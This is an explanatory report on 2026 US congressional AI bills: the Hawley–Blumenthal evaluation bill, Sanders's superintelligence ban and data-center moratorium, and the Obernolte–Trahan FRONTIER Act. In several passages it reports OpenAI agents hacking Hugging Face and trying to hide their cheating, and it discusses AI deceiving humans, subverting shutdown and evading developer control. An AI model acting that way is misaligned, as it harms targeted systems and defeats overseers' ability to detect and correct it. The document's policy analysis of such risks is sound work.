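Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) describes Hawley as one of the most vocal Republican skeptics of AI and a possible presidential candidate for 2028. He was betting that worries about children, jobs and electricity bills could turn his party against the big technology companies. The bill's coverage of labor markets fits that strategy. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, quotes him as saying that Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labor protections "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal adds that companies have "rushed to market" with unsafe products that often lack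 basic testing.

Both senators argued that Congress and the public needed better information about AI's risks, and neither presented the bill as a way to slow AI down. The bill's statement of purpose says that Congress should base its regulations on "empirical testing". Starting with a testing program is sensible, because members who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to test it. The emphasis on information also made the bill easier for a Republican to defend than a limit on training.

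Hawley's emphasis changed during 2026. In June he wrote in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026) that "Tech companies won't change unless the law forces them to change." But the article's discussion of safety was about chatbots that harm children, not testing frontier models. By September he was talking mostly about AI agents that hack computers. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported that he had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack. He was unsure that AI would cause human extinction, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, but the cyberattacks worried him deeply.

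Federal officials were already testing some models informally. Hawley told Roll Call that he was glad of it but wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue. This was probably his best argument to other Republicans, because a law would keep a future president from simply dropping the testing their own administration was doing.

### Objections

Reason objected mainly that the bill would make developers spend time and money on precautions instead of on staying ahead of other countries. It quoted Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill would not let officials reject a model for being dangerous, so Ball's description is wrong if that is what he meant. It is closer to how the bill might work in practice, because the secretary could block a developer's releases by never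 declaring the developer compliant.

The direct cost is a weaker objection. Frontier developers already test their models before release, and the government would pay for its own tests. Most of the added expense would come from preparing and transferring the materials, and from any waiting. The sponsors answered the argument about competition by saying that speed could not be the only goal. They also told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," in a letter that Solender quotes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

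Critics also worried about secrecy. Coyle, in *Review* (2025), objected that the bill doesn't limit the department's sharing of what it collects, whether by choice or in response to public requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The concern about public requests seems overstated, because the act exempts trade secrets and classified information, and another federal law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets.

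Theft is a more serious risk. If the department collected weights from every frontier developer, a spy could steal them all from one place. The bill helps by making the testing classified. It also provides that the secretary's requests "may" include weights, so officials could leave them with the companies and run tests there. But it sets no security standard for weights the department takes.

Coyle also predicted that the program would turn into a regulator, reasoning that the bill doesn't forbid the department to regulate. But a federal agency can use only the powers Congress has given it, and this bill gives the department no power to set safety rules for models. The prediction is more plausible politically, because the bill orders the department to recommend licensing requirements, and a program with seven years of test results and a staff to defend it would be a natural place for Congress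 to put a licensing system.

The Energy Department was a plausible choice because it has more experience than most agencies with large computations and dangerous secrets. It runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and does a lot of classified work, including on nuclear weapons. However, the Commerce Department already had a center that evaluated frontier models, and a second program might duplicate its work. Lori Trahan, whose own bill put the Commerce Department in charge, told a Washington audience that AI safety should be "out in the open where the public can see it" and not inside the national security agencies. Blumenthal said he wanted "a federal entity" to scrutinize the models, which leaves room for a different agency.

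Some supporters of regulation wanted more than testing before release. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in Biometric Update, said such testing "is important, but it is not enough", because some harms appear only after people start using a model. He wanted developers to report those harms as they occurred, which S. 2938 does not require. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still welcomed the bill as a serious attempt at oversight, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

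### A year in committee

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who later negotiated his own AI bill. Hawley chaired a subcommittee of the Homeland Security Committee, so he could hold hearings on AI but could not schedule a vote on S. 2938.

Marsha Blackburn, who chaired a Commerce Committee subcommittee, signed on as a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News, she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it. The bill still hadn't been considered by June, when Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks it, showed the original referral as the latest action. With Blackburn, three senators publicly backed the bill, which would need 60.

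Hawley had more success with a bill about children. His GUARD Act, unrelated to the defense measure of the same name, would punish companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or encourage them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in April 2026, but in June Hawley complained of pressure to keep it from a full Senate vote. The testing bill, which would let the government demand the largest AI companies' most valuable secrets, was always going to be harder to pass.

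Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in mid-September, writing to congressional leaders to ask for a vote after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that AI might threaten human survival. The senators argued that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what these systems could do, and that Congress could not wait much longer. Solender reported the letter in Axios on September 15, a day before the House left for the campaign, so even a quick Senate vote would almost certainly have come too late for the bill to become law before the midterms.

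On September 29, exactly a year after introducing the bill, Hawley argued in a *Washington Post* op-ed that developers should have to put their models through national security testing before deployment. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported only that "at least one Republican" supported mandatory testing of frontier models. That slightly understates Blackburn's support, but it indicates how little support Hawley had built in his party.

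His subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI the next day, where Blumenthal asked for support for S. 2938. Most of the other Republicans talked about China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about AI but said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind. Rick Scott of Florida also stressed staying competitive. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, was more open to new rules and asked the witnesses about transparency and incident reporting, but requiring those would be a much weaker measure than a ban on deployment.

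Some witnesses wanted Congress to go further than the bill. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behavior, recommended "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees throughout a model's development. These would cover internal use of models, which the bill does not address. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested that Congress might require companies to devote fewer resources to making AI more capable. This would slow development directly, which S. 2938 does not try to do.

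Hawley spent much of the hearing on legal liability. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, were planning an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. A year earlier, Hawley had joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on a broader bill that would let consumers sue over harm from AI as they can over a defective toy (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

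Liability has some advantages over testing, since it needs no new agency and officials can't use it to hold up a release. Hawley said that people who make a product "in a reckless kind of way" should be responsible if it does serious damage. The threat of lawsuits might persuade a company to test a model for longer, but the company would decide how long, and courts would step in only after someone had been hurt. Proving a crime could also be difficult. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human defendants in mind.

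Senators left Washington that week with S. 2938 still in Cruz's committee.

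## Bills to ban superintelligence or halt data centers

Bernie Sanders wrote the two 2026 bills that would have slowed AI development most directly. One would have banned superintelligence and paused work on the largest models until a new federal department had written rules for them. The other would have stopped the construction of AI data centers. Either bill would have limited what companies could build from the day it became law, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have let them train any model they wanted.

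### What the superintelligence bill would forbid

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they introduced it on September 23 with a narrower definition of superintelligence. Their original summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The best models of September 2026 arguably did that already, so this wording might have outlawed products that millions of people were using. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the later text covers a system that beats people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

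The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system and immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, and OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed it in 2023. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and a lot of specialized software needs far less computation. But the pause would affect every company competing to build the best general-purpose models.

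After the pause, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would in effect license the industry. A company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some reporters mistakenly thought the Hawley–Blumenthal bill included this kind of approval system. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of outside experts would advise it.

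People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compared to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to their summary, companies could also face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A large developer could not absorb this penalty as a cost of doing business, as it might the $1 million a day in S. 2938.

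### Banning a system before it exists

Developers can calculate how many operations a training run will use before they start it, but not whether the resulting system will beat people in most domains. To find out, someone would have to choose the domains, decide which people to compare the system with, and run the tests, and by then the developer might already have committed the crime. Testing whether a system could disempower humanity is even harder because nobody can safely run the experiment, so officials would have to guess from the system's narrower abilities.

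The bill partly addresses this with a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying the system's own functions. Accounts differ on whether the bill bans systems with these characteristics. Roll Call reported that it does, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

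The ban's effect depends largely on which account is right. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, so at least some existing models can deceive people. A strict ban on precursors might therefore force companies to withdraw models they already sell. If the list is only a guide to what officials should look for, the ban would have little effect until a system came much closer to superintelligence.

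The vague definition could also slow development, because an executive who risks 20 years in prison and does not know exactly what is illegal will probably avoid any work that might be. But American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what is illegal, and the first company prosecuted would raise this defense.

For the first year or two, the pause would matter much more than the ban, because officials can measure computation and the pause would take effect at once. The pause has no end date, but work could resume once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and major federal rules often take more than a year to write. Few agencies ever fill every post, so the pause might never end if "fully staffed" were read literally. But a president who disliked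 the pause could end it within months by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules, and Trump would have had good reason to do so.

### What the data-center bill would halt

Sanders's earlier bill regulates data centers, so it doesn't need to define superintelligence. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, which he introduced on March 25, construction or upgrading of AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" once the bill becomes law. Builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites and could not start planned ones. The bill does not define "upgrading," but the word would probably also stop owners from replacing old chips with faster ones.

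Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data center if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Twenty megawatts is about 2% of the power of Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, which the research group Epoch AI put at 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. But the size limit is unclear, because a site of any size also counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", another term that the bill leaves undefined. Large conventional data centers without the special racks or cooling could still go ahead, as long as they were not used for AI work at scale.

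To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that together:

- require the federal government to approve AI products before their release
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public
- ensure that new data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- let affected communities reject a data center
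- forbid subsidies for new data centers and require union jobs there
- state explicitly that the moratorium is over.

Some of these conditions may be impossible to meet. Any large data center that draws power from a grid with gas plants adds to emissions. However, one Congress can't bind the next, so a later Congress could repeal the moratorium through an ordinary law, even if none of the conditions had been met.

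S. 4214 has weak enforcement provisions for such a drastic bill. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill contains no fines or prison terms. The government would presumably have to ask a court to stop a builder who ignored the law.

To keep companies from building abroad instead, S. 4214 would also require the commerce secretary to block exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The United States would not have such laws when the export ban began, and probably no other country would either, so the ban would apply to every other country, including allies such as Britain and Japan.

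### What a one-year halt would hold back

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. A rough calculation from that figure shows why the export ban matters so much. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing capacity, 80 of them in the United States (a round number for illustration, not an estimate). Suppose also that total capacity grows as fast as sales, companies install chips as soon as they buy them, no old chips wear out, and everyone in the United States obeys the law.

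| Capacity after one year | United States | Other countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| US halt; other countries grow as before | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| US halt; chips meant for US sites go abroad | 80 | 170 | 250 |
| US halt; export ban also stops all growth abroad | 80 | 20 | 100 |

In each case with a halt, the United States ends the year with 60% less capacity than it would have had. World capacity could be anywhere from 0% to 60% lower. Both extremes are unlikely, because other countries could not find power and buildings for 120 extra units in a year, and an American export ban would not stop China from making its own chips. A result near the second row is more plausible, which would leave the world with a little over half the capacity it would otherwise have had.

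New models would be delayed by less than a year, because the existing 80 units would keep running. A company might take three months to train its best model and want to use 2.5 times as much computing for the next one. After a year of normal growth, it could train the next model in three months too. After a year of no growth, training would take seven and a half months on its old chips, a delay of four and a half months. The company could avoid the delay by moving chips from customers to training. But if training had been using 20% of its chips, it would now need 50%, and the company would have to serve fewer customers or charge them more.

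A longer halt would have a much larger effect. Two years of growth at this rate would multiply capacity by 6.25, so the equivalent run on old chips would take almost 19 months. Shifting chips from customers to training would no longer be enough, since training would need 125% of the company's capacity. Researchers could still find ways to get better models from the same hardware, and slower access to new chips would give them a strong reason to look.

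The ban on upgrades matters too. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026), Epoch AI credits newer chips with most of the recent growth in capacity to run AI agents. A halt that stopped new buildings but let owners put the latest chips in old ones would slow that growth much less.

### The case for stopping

Sanders and Casar relied heavily on the companies' own statements. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as each committing to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses them of racing ahead anyway. It says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach that led to the Hugging Face attack. If a company can take that long to notice it has lost control, it cannot reliably keep a promise to stop in time.

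This is a good argument for taking the decision away from the companies but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because better monitoring might have caught the agents within minutes. The case for a permanent ban also depends on the claim that a mistake with superintelligence would be impossible to correct, which some people in the industry accept. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path and endorsed the bill, as did Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

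The data-center bill has the practical advantage that inspectors can find a building far more easily than they can judge a model. It also has more potential supporters, because people who dislike data centers for their noise or their effect on electricity bills can support it without believing that AI might kill anyone. When Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill, Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with local moratoriums (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

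Perhaps the best argument for the moratorium is that gridlock would work against the AI companies. They couldn't build again until Congress acted, and the filibuster would protect the restriction instead of blocking it. The richest companies in the country would then want an AI safety law passed quickly. But the filibuster also makes the bill dangerous if the moratorium turns out to be a mistake, since 41 senators could keep it in force for years.

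### Objections from both parties

Republican leaders rejected the idea that a law was needed. Speaker Johnson, who had ruled out a moratorium because of China, told reporters that AI companies "can self-police" and could slow down on their own if they wanted to, Roll Call reported. Casar replied that no other industry gets to set its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk. Johnson also ignores competition. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, which is the usual reason for passing a law that applies to all of them.

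Trump wanted the United States to build superintelligence, and he was not going to sign a law that sent people to prison for developing it. The day before Sanders introduced his bill to ban it, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

Many Democrats preferred measures milder than a ban. On the day the bill was introduced, Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Lori Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that worries about superintelligence, declined to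 endorse a ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

There were exceptions, such as Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backed a pause on advanced AI in mid-September, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). But news reports of the superintelligence bill's introduction named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors.

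Democratic support for the data-center bill was also thin. Sanders introduced S. 4214 alone, and Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) still listed no cosponsors in late April. Ocasio-Cortez did not introduce the House version until June 24 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Including Ocasio-Cortez, fewer than one in 20 House Democrats sponsored the bill. Nearly all the other House Democrats who voted in September supported the Ratepayer Protection Act, which set no limit on building data centers.

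Neither of Sanders's bills got out of committee. S. 4214 went to Ted Cruz's committee and the House version to Brett Guthrie's, so both depended on chairmen who had tried to block state AI laws. The Associated Press reported on the day Sanders introduced the bill that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a story PBS published as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The superintelligence bill had even less chance before the midterms, because Sanders and Casar introduced it a week after the House left to campaign.

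The bill's sponsors may not have expected it to pass. Fortune described it as a sign of how progressives would approach AI in the midterms and the 2028 presidential race, and several possible candidates released AI plans in the same weeks. A bill written to signal a campaign position can be as strict as its sponsors like, since they don't need to win 60 votes in the Senate.

### Sanders and Bannon at the same event

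On September 15, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House adviser, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, organized it to push Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). In March, the institute had issued 33 principles, including one that humans must stay in charge of AI. The day after the assembly, Sanders hosted a briefing at the Capitol where AI experts spoke to senators.

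Sanders and Bannon shared a slogan, and both also opposed data centers. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, wrote that AI was disrupting the usual political alliances. But Bannon could not sponsor a bill or vote for one. Sanders needed Republican senators, but he named none when he introduced his ban eight days later.

Even Republicans who shared Sanders's fears would have found his bills hard to support. One created a cabinet department, and the other demanded union jobs, climate protections and a way of sharing AI companies' wealth. In June he had also proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. A bill with only a training limit and a short list of penalties might have attracted one or two Republicans, far fewer than the 13 it would have needed in the Senate even if every Democrat backed it.

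The senators who spoke to the Associated Press that week did not sound ready to act. Rick Scott of Florida listed other work Congress had not finished and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, thought Congress would wait for a disaster. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he said, in remarks that Stanciuc quotes.

Republicans and Democrats wrote AI bills together in 2025 and 2026 on testing, kill switches and safety reports, but they avoided limits on training. Trahan told the Pro-Human Assembly that her bill with Obernolte should "just be the start".

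## The Obernolte–Trahan bill: safety reports in exchange for limits on state law

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill would give AI companies one national rule on catastrophic risk in place of several state ones. In return, the companies would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and let outsiders check their work. Nearly all of these are disclosure requirements, which would not delay AI development. But the bill would also let the commerce secretary halt the training of a model in an emergency, a power the Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't give any official.

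### From a long draft to a short bill

The sponsors released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes other titles in the draft on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

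On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft about frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, or the FRONTIER Act. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined them. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would preempt fewer kinds of state law than the draft, but it drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress repealed it. In September, Roll Call still reported a three-year limit, which was in the draft but is not in the bill.

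### Which companies, and what they would owe

The FRONTIER Act uses the familiar compute threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers by how much they have earned and spent on AI over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers listed above it in this table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above the threshold | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
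| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from using models internally |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Hire a licensed organization to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If researchers learned to train dangerous models with much less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

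The framework is a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses test results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these plans.

Catastrophic risk has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

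- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of people to harm themselves in separate incidents would not qualify, because no single incident would be large enough. Job losses, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would direct officials to study, don't count either.

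The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably did far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would still have had to report it, because the bill separately requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a model. But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, so the government might have learned of it more than two weeks after it began.

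### Private verifiers and a new office

The largest developers would deal mostly with independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, a verifier would report on whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. Safeguards would meet that standard if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

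That standard could permit a lot of risk. If a verifier simply multiplied probability by damage, a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage would have an expected cost of $20 million. The model would pass if its benefits were worth more than $20 million, which a popular commercial model could earn in a day.

King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal yet for governing frontier AI. He likes that it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, so that verifiers can change their methods as models improve. But each developer would choose its own verifier, and a verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, and Commerce could revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe.

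All this would depend on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the reports. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the bill hardly sets up this office, and the text supports this. The bill gives the under secretary many duties, but it creates the post only in a line in the list of definitions and funds it only through fees to cover the register of developers. The June draft had provisions on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's existing testing center, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The July bill doesn't mention the center.

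For most violations, the US attorney general could seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation per day and a court order to comply. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports could also sue, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. States could therefore enforce the law if a president would not, though the president's appointees would have written the standards.

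### Could it delay a model?

The routine duties would cause very little delay. A developer must publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" the release, so it could do both on the same day. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without registering, but registering takes only a form and a fee. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day.

The duty to follow a published framework has more potential to slow development. If a company's framework included a promise to pause when its safeguards were no longer adequate for its technology, breaking that promise would be illegal. But unless Commerce's minimum requirements prevented it, the company could delete the promise, release the model the same day, and publish a justification for the change up to 30 days later.

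A bad report from a verifier would not stop a release either. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it had addressed the problems or intended to, and 30 days to publish the report with secrets removed. No clause expressly requires it to fix the problems or hold the model back in the meantime, although Commerce might add such a rule. Some companies might wait anyway, because customers and insurers could react badly to a published failure.

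The emergency power is different. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension of development would be a training limit, though one that applied to a single company's model. It would work in stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without a technical assessment and, if the danger is urgent enough, without warning. It lasts up to 45 days.
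2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The secretary must show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with a written finding, and renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal needs a new finding, but the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

A model could therefore be off limits for 135 days before the secretary had to justify a renewal. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade the order by making a slightly different model. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

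The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, that definition covers a risk that exists today even if the disaster might be years away. A court might well insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but except on constitutional claims, it could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the provisional order lapse with almost no judicial check, though not a second time on the same facts.

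The bill would also restrain the government by making these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration delayed some releases in 2026 by other means. Had the bill been law, developers could have challenged any delay based on such a risk. The government could probably still limit models for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

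On paper, the bill requires disclosure and creates an emergency power to slow or stop AI development. Its sponsors did not present it as a way to slow AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promises protection from catastrophe "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". The bill would probably have had little effect on training schedules under Trump, but a later president could have used the emergency power much more often.

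### What the states would lose

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists three state laws that the July bill would preempt: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both closely resemble the federal bill, which defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does.

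| | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Official can suspend training | Yes, in an emergency | No | No |

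On these points the FRONTIER Act is at least as strict as either state law, so replacing those laws with it would have increased the restrictions on the largest developers. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, said the June draft traded away state laws "for nothing in return". That claim is hard to defend for the July bill, which also leaves states free to protect children and to apply consumer, civil rights and privacy laws to companies that use AI.

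The July bill does not protect employees who report dangers. The June draft did, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. SB 53 also protects them, and that part of it would probably survive, since the bill preempts state law only on transparency about risk, outside auditing and incident reporting.

Even within those three subjects, the bill might not override existing state laws. It forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but does not define "new." If the word means created after the bill becomes law, California could go on enforcing SB 53. The sponsors' summary suggests that it could not, and companies would surely cite that summary in court.

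Under the bill's wording, a state could not require a developer to publish its test results, but it might still be able to take the stricter step of banning the release of dangerous models, because a ban is not obviously a rule about transparency, auditing or reporting. The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul got that ban removed. If another state passed a similar ban, a court might still decide that it conflicted with the federal law.

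The larger loss would come later, because only Congress could strengthen the rules on subjects the federal bill took over, and Congress had failed to pass any of its own. Without the bill, any state can copy another's law and make it stricter, and California, New York and Illinois each passed a frontier safety law within about a year. So Haworth's other complaint, that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", is a good one.

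### Why neither side would go first

Trump wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws without imposing most of the bill's duties. On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations he had ordered in December, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied the same day that the plan was "light on protection". A bill with licensed verifiers, yearly audits and prison terms doesn't look minimally burdensome, so Trump was far from certain to sign it even if Congress had passed it.

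The filibuster prevented Republicans from passing preemption alone. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. Jung works at TechFreedom, a think tank generally wary of technology regulation. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, so accepting federal duties was already a large shift for him.

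Democrats had a practical reason to distrust the deal, because states would lose their powers before the federal duties took effect. The July bill sets no later date for preemption, so states would lose those powers as soon as it became law. Had Congress enacted the bill in mid-September 2026, companies would have had until September 2027 to publish their frameworks. Verification would have begun around March 2028, assuming that Commerce took its full 180 days to write the rules and licensed a verifier immediately afterwards. Democrats would also have been relying on Trump's appointees at Commerce, because the verification duty would never begin if they did not license a verifier.

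Companies faced the reverse risk, that a later Congress could repeal the preemption but keep the duties, leaving them subject to both federal and state rules. The June draft's three-year limit on preemption would have increased this risk, since state laws could have returned without a vote in Congress. The July bill was a more reasonable trade because it helped companies by removing the limit and helped states by preempting state law on fewer subjects.

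In June, LawAI, a legal think tank, called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it." It advised Congress not to pass the draft, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill narrowed the preemption. Peters, who had backed the draft in order to improve it, said advice from researchers and advocates had produced a better bill.

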